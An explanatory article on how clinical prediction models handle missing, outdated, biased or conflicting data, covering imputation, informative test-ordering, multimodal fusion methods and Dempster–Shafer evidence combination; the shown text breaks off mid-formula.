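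Mistakes in modelling missing values can be serious. The first published version of QRISK, a British tool for predicting heart disease and stroke, showed no link between cholesterol and cardiovascular risk, although that link is well established. Sterne and colleagues trace the error mainly to two faults in the imputation. The developers left the outcome out of the imputation model, so people who later developed heart disease were given the same kind of cholesterol values as everyone else, which weakened the link. They also calculated a ratio from two imputed values, which produced extreme numbers. One of those values, HDL cholesterol, was missing for 70% of patients.

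Including the outcome in the imputation is a problem for prediction, because the outcome is unknown when the model runs. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, built models with and without it and found no obvious difference, but their predictors were only weakly related to the outcome, so the choice may matter more in other settings. Single imputation by regression is easier to run live than multiple imputation. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, says it can perform well, though multiple imputation tends to be more stable.

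### When the order predicts better than the result

The decision to order a test is evidence about the patient, but all these methods treat a gap as a nuisance. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how strong that evidence is. They took all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two large Boston hospitals from July 2005 to July 2006 and checked whether the record listed them as alive three years after that period ended. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they compared how well survival was predicted by the result and by the circumstances of the order: the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. Every model also included age, sex and race.

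For 233 of 272 tests (86%), whether a patient had the test was associated with their chance of survival, regardless of the result. With 211 of these tests, tested patients were more likely to die than untested ones. They were more likely to survive with the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

The team then built models from pairs of consecutive tests. Either the result or the timing improved predictions for 174 kinds of test, and the timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). For most tests, a model that used both predicted best. In a separate analysis of readmission within 30 days, timing was a better predictor than the result for 56 of 70 tests.

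High or low white blood cell counts can indicate infection, leukaemia or other illness, so patients with normal counts should have better outcomes.

| Patients | Alive three years later |
|---|---|
| Normal count, tested at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Low count, tested at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| High count, tested at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal count, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| High count, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

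Doctors rarely order a blood count at 4 am unless they are worried about a patient. Many of the night-time tests were on people already in hospital, which explained some but not all of the difference.

Agniel and colleagues got the 68% from very simple models that each used one kind of test, so that they could compare the two sorts of information. A model with dozens of results, diagnoses and drugs might gain much less from timing. The data are also 20 years old and come from two hospitals in one city.

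*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) used 39 blood tests to predict complications in patients with myeloma or ovarian cancer. The full model reached an average AUROC of 0.734, while a model that used only the number of measurements and the period they covered reached 0.649. The test results therefore improved the predictions a good deal, but a model could appear moderately accurate without using any of them.

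When measurements are taken can also mislead researchers studying physiology. Blood glucose in critically ill patients appeared to follow a daily biological rhythm, but *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that later work attributed at least part of the pattern to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

### Methods that use the gaps

A missingness indicator is an extra variable that equals 1 if a value is missing and 0 if it is present. Developers fill the gap with a fixed number, and the model learns a separate adjustment for patients without a result. Filling gaps with an impossible value such as −1 has a similar effect because, as Shahin and colleagues point out, anyone can tell from that value whether a test was ordered. Developers who use such a value may give their model this information unintentionally.

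Gao and colleagues compared indicators with the other methods on 30,862 periods in which patients at a Belgian hospital had a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein. The task was to predict a bloodstream infection within seven days, and 3.1% of these periods ended in one. Over 100 random splits of the data, the indicator method reached an average AUROC of up to 0.782, compared with 0.776 for filling in the median and 0.768 for regression. Adding indicators to the more elaborate methods raised the best average only to 0.783. The differences were small, but the indicator method was also the fastest.

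However, a simulation based on falls in older adults, *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, found no overall benefit from missing-value indicators when patients had repeated visits. Its imputation got 45% to 60% of the yes-or-no values wrong, which may have affected the comparison.

Indicators are reliable only if missing values stay related to outcomes as they were in the training data. They also cannot distinguish between the reasons a value is missing. In the lactate example, suppose that 3% of untested patients died, because doctors mostly skipped the test in people who looked well. The indicator would lower the prediction for anyone without a result from 8% to 3%. That is right on average, but it makes the patient whose sample was lost, and whose true risk is 69%, look even safer.

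Some decision-tree methods can handle missing values without filling them in. A tree repeatedly divides patients using rules such as "lactate above 2". At each division, the popular program XGBoost sends patients with a missing value down whichever branch gave the smaller error in training. This works much like a missing-value indicator and depends on the same assumption about test-ordering habits.

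Learned decay addresses the age of a measurement. In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (2018), Che, Purushotham and colleagues introduced GRU-D, a neural network that replaces a missing value with a mixture of the patient's last value and the average:

estimate = γ × last value + (1 − γ) × average

γ = exp(−max(0, w × time since measurement + b))

The network learns w and b for each variable, so it can discount a heart rate reading within minutes and a slowly changing blood test over days. Suppose that w is 0.1 per hour, b is 0, the last lactate was 6.0 and the average is 2.0. The estimate is then 5.3 after two hours, 3.5 after ten and 2.4 after 22. In the invented model, the risk of death falls from 69% at the time of the test to 55%, 23% and 11% at those times, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient. Decay towards the average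 works for patients who recover, but it makes those who stay ill and are not retested look safer than they are.

Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, originally encoded only the order of their inputs, so two tests an hour apart looked the same as two tests a month apart. In *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, Mendes, Pereira and colleagues (2026) instead encode the time elapsed, on a logarithmic scale that preserves differences between events close together. They handle gaps mainly by masking, which leaves missing values out of the calculation. Masking a single blood test requires a separate input unit for each test, because a unit that represents the whole blood panel can only be masked as a whole. The benchmark MuteBench examines this coarser kind of loss for whole data sources.

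### When testing habits change

A model that relies on which tests doctors order can fail when testing habits change, even if the illness and the patients stay the same. Groenwold (2020) demonstrated this in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* with 20,000 simulated patients. About half had no value for the one predictor that doctors could measure, and patients at higher risk were more likely to have it measured. He trained models on these patients and applied them to 20,000 new ones under different testing habits.

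| Testing habits in use | AUROC with indicator | AUROC with multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| Everyone tested | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Random half tested | 0.541 | 0.663 |

Under the original testing habits, the indicator model beat a model trained and tested on complete data, which scored 0.663, because the gaps carried information about an unrecorded risk factor. When testing became random, the model still treated untested patients as low-risk and did little better than guessing. When everyone had the test, it ranked patients as well as the complete-data model, so the AUROC alone would not have revealed that its predicted risks were on average 10 percentage points too high. The predictions were too high because the model had learned the relationship between the predictor and the outcome only from tested patients, who were at higher risk.

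Hospitals change what they order and record for ordinary reasons. Gao and colleagues' model included the drug ciclosporin as a predictor, but their hospital rarely ordered it after 2017. They also describe a hypothetical hospital that begins to require nurses to tick a box for every routine check, after which a missing check no longer suggests a healthy patient. Their own comparison could not measure the effects of such changes because the training and test patients came from the same hospital and the same two years, which favours missing-value indicators.

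An outdated test result can lead a model to underestimate the danger a patient is in. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded every prediction that BEACON, an early-warning model running in intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern, made for 212 patients over 114 days. In the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. All these patients were about to deteriorate, so the low scores were wrong. The model had apparently learned to associate a lack of recent lactate tests with low risk, because doctors stop testing lactate when they are no longer worried.

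BEACON's developers had looked for this problem before deployment and found only a minor effect. But their test had excluded times when blood pressure or lactate was missing, because they considered those times too ambiguous to label, and those were the times when the last result was likely to be old. A better test would include them. Developers can also change only the age of the last result in one patient's data and measure how much the prediction changes.

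A model may change the testing habits it depends on. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of BEACON's alarms for circulatory failure, compared with 60% for randomly chosen periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues caution that the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration independently. If alarms do prompt tests, a recent test will partly reflect the model's earlier output. Groenwold expects habits to change most when doctors know which measurements a model uses, as they do with a printed score chart. A commercial sepsis model that followed clinicians' orders raised a related problem.

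Testing a model at a second hospital does not fully separate the effects of illness from those of doctors' test-ordering habits. In a worked example by Shahin and colleagues, patients with identical model summaries had outcome rates 9.6 percentage points apart at different sites, although the disease process was the same. This gap arose because the hospitals treated different mixes of patients and the summaries had lost some of the relevant detail. Tests given to every patient make it easier to separate illness from ordering habits, because doctors do not choose who has a result.

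### Values that are present but wrong

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and the device can read too high in people with darker skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with oxygen levels in arterial blood taken at almost the same time. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, a range that usually causes little alarm, the true level at the University of Michigan was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. In data from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

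These percentages apply to patients whose doctor had ordered an arterial sample, and may differ for others. The study also used recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin colour.

A falsely high oxygen reading can delay the patient's next check. On the NEWS2 chart, an oxygen level of 86% scores three points, which on its own calls for checks at least every hour. A false reading of 94% scores one point, and if everything else is normal, the next check may be four to six hours away. A model then receives one value that is too high and few later ones that could correct it.

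Imputation cannot correct this error because no values are missing. If the developers also use oximeter readings to define the label, such as "oxygen below 90%", some patients with dangerously low oxygen count as healthy in both the training and the test data. The model can then appear equally accurate for Black and white patients even though it misses low oxygen more often in Black patients. Comparing its predictions with arterial blood samples separately for each group can reveal the error.

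Unequal testing has a similar effect. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues matched emergency patients by age, sex, complaint and urgency, and found testing rates up to 4.5% higher for white patients than for Black patients (*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias in AI*, 2024). The gap is modest, but many labels depend on a test, and developers often count untested patients as free of the disease.

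Suppose that 10% of the patients in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors test 90% of the ill patients in the first group and only 80% in the second. The record then shows the disease in 9% of the first group and 8% of the second. A model that reproduces these figures underestimates the risk by a tenth in the first group and a fifth in the second. It still appears perfectly calibrated for both groups, because the data used to evaluate it have the same undercount.

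Unequal testing also distorts the values that programs fill in. Sterne and colleagues describe a case in which wealthier people are more likely to have their blood pressure measured and less likely to have high blood pressure. If the imputation leaves out wealth, the blood pressures it fills in for poorer people are too low on average.

### Using the same procedure in live care

The imputation method is part of the model because it supplies the missing inputs. A hospital that changes the method is therefore running a model that nobody has validated. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) examined combinations of methods across development, validation and live use, and found that many common ones gave biased estimates of how well the model would perform in use. If the live model will accept patients with missing values, developers need to use the same imputation method in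 development and validation. If it will require complete data, multiple imputation is suitable for both stages.

Developers often break this rule without noticing, for example by validating a model only on patients with complete data and then using it on everyone, or by filling gaps using later measurements. Suppose a patient's lactate is 2.0 at 6 am and 6.0 at 6 pm. A straight line between the two gives 4.0 at noon, and the invented model then gives a risk of 31%. In live use at noon, only the morning result would be available, and the model would give 8%. The test used information from the evening, which made the model look better than it is.

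Multiple imputation is also hard to use in live systems, because standard software often works on a whole dataset at once, while a live system has to handle one new patient within seconds. Gao and colleagues solved this problem by saving the imputation models from the training data and applying them unchanged to the test patients. Few other developers seem to plan for it. For 11 of 16 earlier models for catheter infections, the developers reported neither how much data was missing nor how they handled it, and none of the publications on the 16 models discussed missing data in live use.

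Even when the method is right, the live software has to extract and prepare the data exactly as was done originally, as Albu and colleagues explain. A programmer who replaces blanks with zero, or recalculates the average from this month's patients, changes the predictions even though the model stays the same. A hospital can catch such differences by running the same incomplete records through the research code and the live system and comparing the results patient by patient. The records should include lost samples, tests that nobody ordered and results that are a day old.

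## Combining several sources in one model

Whole sources may be missing even after the gaps within each available source have been filled. Wang and Yang (2025), in *MoE-Health*, counted which sources MIMIC-IV contains for 31,088 hospital admissions of intensive-care patients. All had structured records, such as vital signs and laboratory values, but 23.5% had no notes and 60.7% had no chest X-ray. Since 37.4% had all three sources, a model that requires every source could not make a prediction for most of these admissions.

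### Where the sources meet

Researchers classify fusion methods by when they combine the sources. For example, a model might have to estimate the probability of pneumonia in a patient with a cough, a high white blood cell count and a chest X-ray that shows a shadow at the base of the right lung.

Early fusion joins the raw inputs and gives them to one model. For example, an X-ray scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, the size Wang and Yang use, has 50,176 brightness values, and adding a patient's 20 laboratory values makes 50,196 inputs. The model can in principle find any relationship between the image and the laboratory values, but the laboratory values are a tiny part of the input, and a model with so many inputs overfits easily. Researchers therefore often use a network trained on other X-rays to condense the image into a shorter list of numbers, then add the laboratory values to that list. Papers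 differ on whether this still counts as early fusion.

In intermediate fusion, also called joint fusion, each source has its own encoder, a network that turns the input into a list of numbers called an embedding. One encoder might turn the laboratory values into 128 numbers and another the X-ray into 128 more. The model joins or averages the two lists, and further layers calculate the probability. These layers can learn that a shadow on the X-ray with a high white cell count suggests pneumonia, while the same shadow with a normal count and signs of heart strain in the blood suggests fluid from heart failure. If the developers train all the parts together, the image encoder can also learn to pick out details that the blood tests don't show.

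Late fusion uses a separate model for each source and combines only their predictions. If the laboratory model predicts a 30% probability of pneumonia and the X-ray model predicts 60%, the average is 45%. The hospital can test and replace each model separately, and if a patient has no X-ray, it can use the laboratory prediction alone. But an average can never be higher than the higher of the two predictions, even when the sources support each other. Suppose 10% of similar patients have pneumonia and each source alone raises the probability to 30%. If the two findings are independent among patients with pneumonia and among those without it, the correct probability is about 62%, but the average is still 30%. A small additional model can learn to correct this, but it can't recover details missing from the predictions, such as what kind of shadow the X-ray showed.

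The table gives AUROCs from two studies that compared all three approaches on MIMIC data. The first three rows are from Wang and Yang, and the last two are from *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (Palo, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | Early | Intermediate | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.790 | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.763 |
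| Readmission within 30 days | 0.616 | 0.637 | 0.623 |
| Death within 48 hours | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.830 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.729 | 0.737 | 0.705 |

Intermediate fusion did best each time, but it never beat the runner-up by more than 0.014. On the enlarged heart task, training runs of the same model differed by more than that. Wang and Yang also list discharge summaries among their notes. These are written at the end of a hospital stay and can reveal the outcome, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

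*Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and Wu, 2026) reported the opposite order. Late fusion predicted death in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.70 for averaged embeddings. The stage at which a model combines its sources therefore seems to matter less than how it weights them and how it handles a missing one.

### Gates and experts

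An ordinary intermediate model applies the same learned weights to every patient. Gated fusion adjusts the balance between sources for each patient:

h = (1 − g) × h_EHR + g × h_image

Here h_EHR and h_image are embeddings of equal length, and the gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that a small network calculates from both. If a value is 2.0 in the records embedding and −1.0 in the image embedding, the combined value is 1.4 when g is 0.2 and −0.4 when g is 0.8.

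In *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction*, Lu and Nemati (2026) used this formula to predict which intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They reasoned that an X-ray adds little for a stable patient but may add a lot when the lungs are changing quickly. The gate has to learn this from prediction errors alone, since nobody labels images as informative or blurred. The model reused each patient's latest X-ray until a newer one arrived. If there was none from intensive care, it could use one up to 72 hours old from another department. The gate takes only the two embeddings as input, not the image's age.

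Lu and Nemati left out patients without an X-ray. Including them takes some care, because replacing a missing image with zeros does not remove its influence. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight and adds a constant, so it turns a zero into the constant, which the gate then uses as if it were information about the patient. The model in *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) sets the missing source to zero both before and after this layer, and its gate also receives an indicator of which sources are present.

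A mixture of experts replaces the single fusion network with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that chooses between them. In Wang and Yang's model, each expert specializes in one combination of sources, such as records and notes without an X-ray, and first trains only on patients with that combination. The router then scores every expert and averages the predictions of the top two, weighted by their scores. If the top two score 0.6 and 0.2, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25, so predictions of 40% and 20% combine to 35%.

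When a source is missing, the model substitutes a list of numbers learned in training, with a separate list for each kind of source. These lists work like the missingness indicators described earlier, so they can cause wrong predictions when an X-ray is missing only because the scanner broke.

Wang and Yang's full model reached an AUROC of 0.818 for predicting death in hospital. The AUROC was 0.788 without the learned lists for absent sources, 0.765 with a plain average in place of the router, and 0.735 with unspecialized experts. Simple early fusion reached 0.790, so part of the drop to 0.735 may come from a poor substitute for the specialized experts rather than from the loss of specialization. The study does not report how much these results vary between training runs.

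### Weighting sources by their precision

The weights that gates and routers learn have no fixed statistical meaning. In a product of experts, the weights follow from how precise each source's estimate is. (The "experts" here are probability curves, one for each source.) Palo and colleagues assume that a hidden quantity z describes the patient's condition. Each source gives an estimate of z in the form of a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a mean μ and a precision τ. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a narrow curve has a high precision. Another curve, the prior, represents what the model assumes before it has any data. The model multiplies the curves together:

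fused curve ∝ prior × (curve of source 1)^r₁ × (curve of source 2)^r₂ × …

The exponent r is a reliability weight between 0 and 1. The logarithm of a Gaussian curve is −½τ(z − μ)² plus a constant. Multiplying curves adds their logarithms, and raising a curve to the power r multiplies its logarithm by r, which has the same effect as multiplying its precision by r. The sum is again the logarithm of a Gaussian, with

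fused precision = τ₀ + r₁τ₁ + r₂τ₂ + …

fused mean = (τ₀μ₀ + r₁τ₁μ₁ + r₂τ₂μ₂ + …) / fused precision

where τ₀ and μ₀ belong to the prior. An absent source adds no term to either sum, so there is nothing to impute.

Suppose z is a single number, and higher values mean a higher risk of death. The prior has a mean of 0 and a precision of 1. The records point to a high risk (mean 1, precision 4), and the X-ray points to a low risk (mean −1, precision 2). Both reliability weights are 1 unless the table gives another value.

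| Evidence | Calculation | Fused mean | Fused precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and X-ray | (4 − 2) / 7 | 0.29 | 7 |
| Records only | 4 / 5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Records and a corrupted X-ray with a precision of 16 | (4 − 16) / 21 | −0.57 | 21 |
| The same, with r = 0.1 for the X-ray | (4 − 1.6) / 6.6 | 0.36 | 6.6 |

Losing the X-ray lowers the fused precision from 7 to 5. Palo and colleagues prove that removing a source can never make the fused estimate more precise if the weights of the other sources stay the same. The third row is the dangerous case because a faulty image with a falsely high precision outweighs the records, and the wrong result is also the most precise in the table. Giving that image a reliability weight of 0.1 brings the estimate back to 0.36, close to the value with a good image.

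The fused precision does not depend on whether the sources agree. If the X-ray had a mean of +1 and a precision of 2, it would support the records, but the fused precision would still be 7. The formula also counts overlapping evidence twice. If the radiologist's report on the same X-ray enters as a third source, again with a mean of −1 and a precision of 2, the fused mean falls from 0.29 to 0, even though the report may add no information to the image. The formula alone does not correct for this overlap, but training can teach the networks to give such pairs less weight.

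In Palo and colleagues' full model, z consists of 32 numbers, and neural networks produce the means, precisions and reliability weights. Only the product of the weight r and the precision τ affects the result, so a weight of 0.1 on a precision of 16 has the same effect as a weight of 0.4 on a precision of 4. The team points out that a learned weight is therefore not the probability that a source is sound. The final layers use only the fused mean, and the team did not check whether the fused precision is related to how accurate a prediction is.

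### When a source is absent

Palo and colleagues tested how well the model predicted death within 48 hours, using 45,036 observations of 6,486 patients. The model combined four sources: structured data, physiological measurements over time, X-rays and text. The AUROC was 0.869 with all four sources. It averaged 0.843 with three, 0.805 with two and 0.743 with one, and 0.798 across all 14 incomplete combinations.

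Flex-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, matched the 0.869 but averaged 0.783 on the incomplete sets. The 95% interval for the difference (0.002 to 0.029) covers variation between five training runs but not between patients, and only 246 test observations were followed by a death. Flex-MoE had a higher AUPRC with complete data (0.294 against 0.243) and a slightly higher one with incomplete data. The averages also give every incomplete set equal weight, including the unlikely case of a patient with only an X-ray. A hospital choosing a model would need to weight each set by how often it occurs there.

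Much of the model's tolerance for missing sources came from how it was trained. Hiding sources at random during training raised the average AUROC on incomplete validation data from 0.786 to 0.812. Adding reliability weights at this point made no real difference. The weights helped only after the team also trained the model to give similar predictions with complete and incomplete data. Adding them then raised the average from 0.810 to 0.825.

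In *MuteBench*, a broader comparison, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested six fusion architectures on nine datasets, including intensive-care records, ECGs, sleep recordings, heart sounds and wearable sensors. They removed either whole channels or stretches of time within each channel, at rates of 20% and 50%. A channel is usually one signal, such as one of the 12 ECG leads, but for MIMIC-IV they removed whole sources.

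Losing whole channels reduced the AUROC more than gaps did on seven of the nine datasets. A model can often fill a gap using the readings before and after it, but an absent channel has no readings to use. At the 50% rate on MIMIC-IV, the three mixture-of-experts models lost an average of 0.072 AUROC when sources were absent and 0.013 when there were gaps.

The mixture-of-experts models also lost the most accuracy in 16 of the 18 comparisons with missing channels, but a model that loses more accuracy can still be the more accurate one. On MIMIC-IV, one of them, FuseMoE, fell from 0.811 to 0.736 when half the sources were removed. ShaSpec, which separates what the sources share from what is specific to each, fell only from 0.656 to 0.615 but was less accurate throughout. Reporting only the drop in accuracy would therefore favour the less accurate model.

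Zheng and colleagues applied the same pattern of missing data to the training, validation and test sets, so the models could learn to handle the kind of incomplete data they were tested on. Performance may drop more if a hospital trains a model on complete records and then loses a data feed. In a smaller experiment, the team trained models on one ECG collection, refitted the final layer on complete recordings from another and removed leads only at test time. At the 50% rate, Flex-MoE's score fell by 0.071 and ShaSpec's by 0.013.

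*GLR-MM* (Sharma, Maheshwari and Manali, 2026) measured the effect of such a mismatch more directly, predicting deaths in hospital from five sources for 9,620 intensive-care stays. With half the sources missing at test time, the model had an AUROC of 0.854 and an AUPRC of 0.480 when trained with 10% missing, and 0.873 and 0.530 when trained with 50% missing. Training with 50% missing also gave better results on complete test data (0.876 against 0.861), so in this case hiding many sources during training did not reduce accuracy.

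Hooman and colleagues trained their model only on patients with structured records, notes and X-rays, then tested it with some sources disabled, without retraining. For predicting death in intensive care, the AUROC was 0.80 with all three sources, 0.76 with records alone, 0.74 with records and notes, and 0.70 with records and X-rays. Adding only notes or only X-rays to the records therefore made predictions worse, probably because the training data included no patients with missing sources.

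An average over many diseases can hide a failure on one of them. Across the 25 conditions that Hooman and colleagues' model also predicted, the average F1 score fell from 0.50 to 0.41 when they removed the notes. For acute stroke and related conditions, it fell from 0.61 to 0.12, while removing the X-rays instead left it at 0.60. The team suspects that the model relied on a shortcut in the notes. Another possible explanation is that chest X-rays and blood tests show little about a stroke. Either way, the model should not be used to predict stroke for patients without notes. A hospital would discover this only by testing each condition with each source removed.

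### Rebuilding an absent source

Some methods estimate what a missing source would have contained. Zheng and colleagues tried this on one of their ECG datasets with a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic signals step by step from random noise. The reconstruction raised the AUROC by 0.001 to 0.038 when leads had gaps, but lowered it by 0.006 to 0.028 when whole leads were missing.

The diffusion model processed each ECG lead separately. When a lead was missing, the model had no information about the patient, so it could only generate a plausible signal that might have belonged to anyone. Classifiers trained on zeros in place of the missing lead did better. This result shows that inventing a signal can do harm, but it leaves open whether a method that used the other 11 leads would help.

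Sharma and colleagues' model estimates the embedding of an absent source partly from the patient's remaining sources and partly from similar patients who have that source. The team compared it with MUSE, a model that links patients and their available sources in a network and does not reconstruct anything.

| Sources removed | AUROC with reconstruction | AUROC of MUSE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.859 | 0.873 |
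| 30% | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| 50% | 0.873 | 0.864 |

Reconstructing missing sources helped only slightly, and only when half the sources were missing. This is plausible because an estimate based on the remaining sources adds no new observation of the patient. At best, it puts the existing evidence in a form that the model's next layers can use more easily. The team removed sources at random, but in real records, patients who had an X-ray may differ from otherwise similar patients who did not.

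### When a source is present but wrong

The computer system can usually detect that an X-ray is missing, but not that an ECG electrode was loose. A model has to recognize such faults from the data, which the reliability weight in Palo and colleagues' model is meant to help it do.

The team tested this on a second task, detecting an enlarged heart from an X-ray, an ECG and 50 laboratory values. They trained the model without corruption, then corrupted one source at a time in the test data, at three levels of severity. The clearest success was with the laboratory values, whose average reliability weight fell from 0.366 to 0.107 as random numbers gradually replaced the real ones. But the AUROC did not fall. It was 0.758 with the real values and 0.769 with random ones. The model evidently gained little from the laboratory values in this task, so ignoring them was easy.

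With the ECG, the weight first fell as it should and then rose.

| Noise added to the ECG | Reliability weight | Effective precision (r × τ) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.447 | 0.123 | 0.758 |
| Mild | 0.396 | 0.112 | 0.758 |
| Moderate | 0.357 | 0.108 | 0.755 |
| Severe | 0.513 | 0.230 | 0.745 |

A severely noisy ECG had almost twice as much influence as a clean one. The encoder had not been trained on such signals and gave this one a low variance. The reliability weight, which the model calculates from the encoder's output, also rose. This is the case in the third row of the earlier example, without the correction in the fourth. Accuracy fell only slightly because the X-ray carried most of the information. The same error could do more harm in a task that depended mainly on the ECG.

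In the mortality task, severely corrupting the structured data lowered its reliability weight only from 0.951 to 0.944, and the weights for X-rays, text and physiological measurements rose slightly when those sources were corrupted. Flex-MoE, which has no separate reliability weight, was marginally more accurate on corrupted data (0.859 against 0.856). The formula can suppress a bad source if the weight is right, but the model did not learn the right weights from training on the outcome alone. Developers could train with deliberately damaged inputs or use a separate check of signal quality. They would then need to test the model on kinds of damage absent from training, because real faults will not all resemble the simulated ones.

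### When sources contradict each other

Researchers worked on combining uncertain evidence long before they applied neural networks to hospital data. One approach is fuzzy sets, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965 to handle vague categories. A temperature of 38.2°C might belong to the set "high fever" to a degree of 0.4, and a white cell count of 18 to the set "raised" to a degree of 0.9. A rule such as "if the fever is high and the count is raised, suspect infection" usually applies to the smaller of the two degrees, 0.4. This degree is not a probability, because the temperature is known exactly and only the meaning of "high" is vague.

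Fuzzy methods are still in use. *FKG-MM* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) combined photographs of the retina with patient data in a network of fuzzy rules to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. Accuracy was 12% to 14% higher than with methods that used the patient data alone. This comparison is weak because doctors diagnose the disease by looking at the retina, so a model using only the photographs would have been harder to beat.

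Dempster–Shafer theory deals with incomplete evidence, whereas fuzzy sets deal with vagueness. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s, and Denœux (2020) describes it as a general framework for reasoning with uncertainty. Ordinary probability has to divide 100% among the individual diagnoses, but Dempster–Shafer theory also lets a source assign some of its support, called mass, to a group of diagnoses without choosing between them.

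Suppose a patient has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. A doctor assigns a mass of 0.6 to meningitis and the other 0.4 to "any of the three", because the evidence supports nothing more specific. The belief in meningitis is the mass that directly supports it, 0.6. Its plausibility is all the mass compatible with it, which is 1. A tumour has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4. The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much the doctor does not know.

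Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each mass from the first by each mass from the second. Every product goes to the diagnoses that both masses allow. If they allow none in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest:

m(X) = (sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all pairs whose overlap is X) / (1 − K)

Here, K is the total conflict. The best-known objection to the rule is an example Zadeh published in 1979. R Project's *Zadeh Example* works through it. Doctor A gives meningitis 99% and a tumour 1%, while Doctor B gives concussion 99% and a tumour 1%.

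| | B: concussion (0.99) | B: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: meningitis (0.99)** | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
| **A: tumour (0.01)** | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, tumour |

The conflict K is 0.9999. The remaining mass of 0.0001 is all assigned to a tumour, and dividing it by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1. The combined result is that the patient certainly has a tumour, even though both doctors considered one very unlikely.

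The result does not depend on the exact numbers. Dezert, Tchamova and Han use 90% and 10% in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example* and also find that a tumour is certain. A product of experts with three possible diagnoses would fail in the same way, because multiplying the two doctors' probabilities for each diagnosis and rescaling them gives the same answer as Dempster's rule.

Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. Doctor A gave concussion a probability of exactly zero, and doctor B did the same for meningitis. If both are right, only a tumour remains, and the conclusion is correct. According to the R Project page, Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the surprising result came more from how Zadeh modelled the situation than from the rule. Real doctors are rarely so sure, so a model of their opinions should allow for the chance that they are wrong.

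A common way to do this is discounting, which moves part of each source's mass to "any of the three". If each doctor is considered 90% reliable, doctor A's masses become 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for a tumour and 0.1 for any of the three, and doctor B's change in the same way. Dempster's rule then gives about 47% each to meningitis and concussion, 1% to a tumour and 5% to any of the three. Discounting has much the same effect as the reliability weight in a product of experts, and it also requires knowing how reliable each source is.

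The R Project page changes the combination rule instead. The new rule assumes only that at least one of the doctors is right, so the patient has what doctor A or doctor B diagnosed. This gives "meningitis or concussion" a mass of 0.98 and a tumour a plausibility of about 0.02. However, this method never narrows the diagnosis when the sources offer different but compatible clues.

Other rules keep Dempster's multiplication but treat the conflict differently. Ronald Yager's rule moves all the conflict to "any of the three", so the result in Zadeh's example is almost total ignorance. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule assigns each conflicting product to "either of the two diagnoses involved", which in this example gives the same result as the R Project's method.

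Dezert and colleagues reject the defence of Dempster's rule. They built an electrical circuit in which the currents through three lamps matched the doctors' opinions, then switched on both halves together. The meningitis and concussion lamps each received about 45% of the current, and the tumour lamp received 10%. This result agrees with common sense, but it is weak evidence about how to combine diagnoses, because the circuit adds the currents and could hardly have produced anything other than an average.

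In a second, stronger example, the first doctor assigns 0.7 to meningitis and 0.3 to "meningitis or concussion". The second assigns 0.7 to a tumour, 0.2 to "meningitis or concussion" and 0.1 to any of the three. Dempster's rule returns exactly the first doctor's opinion, so the second doctor's has no effect. Tchamova and Dezert, in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (2012), call this dictatorial power. The cause is again an absolute zero, because the first doctor assigned nothing to a tumour. A single overconfident source can easily override another in this way, and nothing in the result shows that it has happened.

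The rule also assumes that its sources are independent and reliable, as Milan Daniel stresses in a paper on common misunderstandings of the theory. Hospital sources are often not independent. If an X-ray supports pneumonia with a mass of 0.6 and leaves 0.4 undecided, combining it with an identical mass from the radiologist's report raises the support to 0.84. The report was based on the same image, so most of this increase may be unjustified.

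Modern evidential methods let neural networks supply the masses. *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, which Palo and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their work, has a network for each source that produces an amount of evidence, zero or more, for every diagnosis. With K diagnoses, the method calculates

S = total evidence + K

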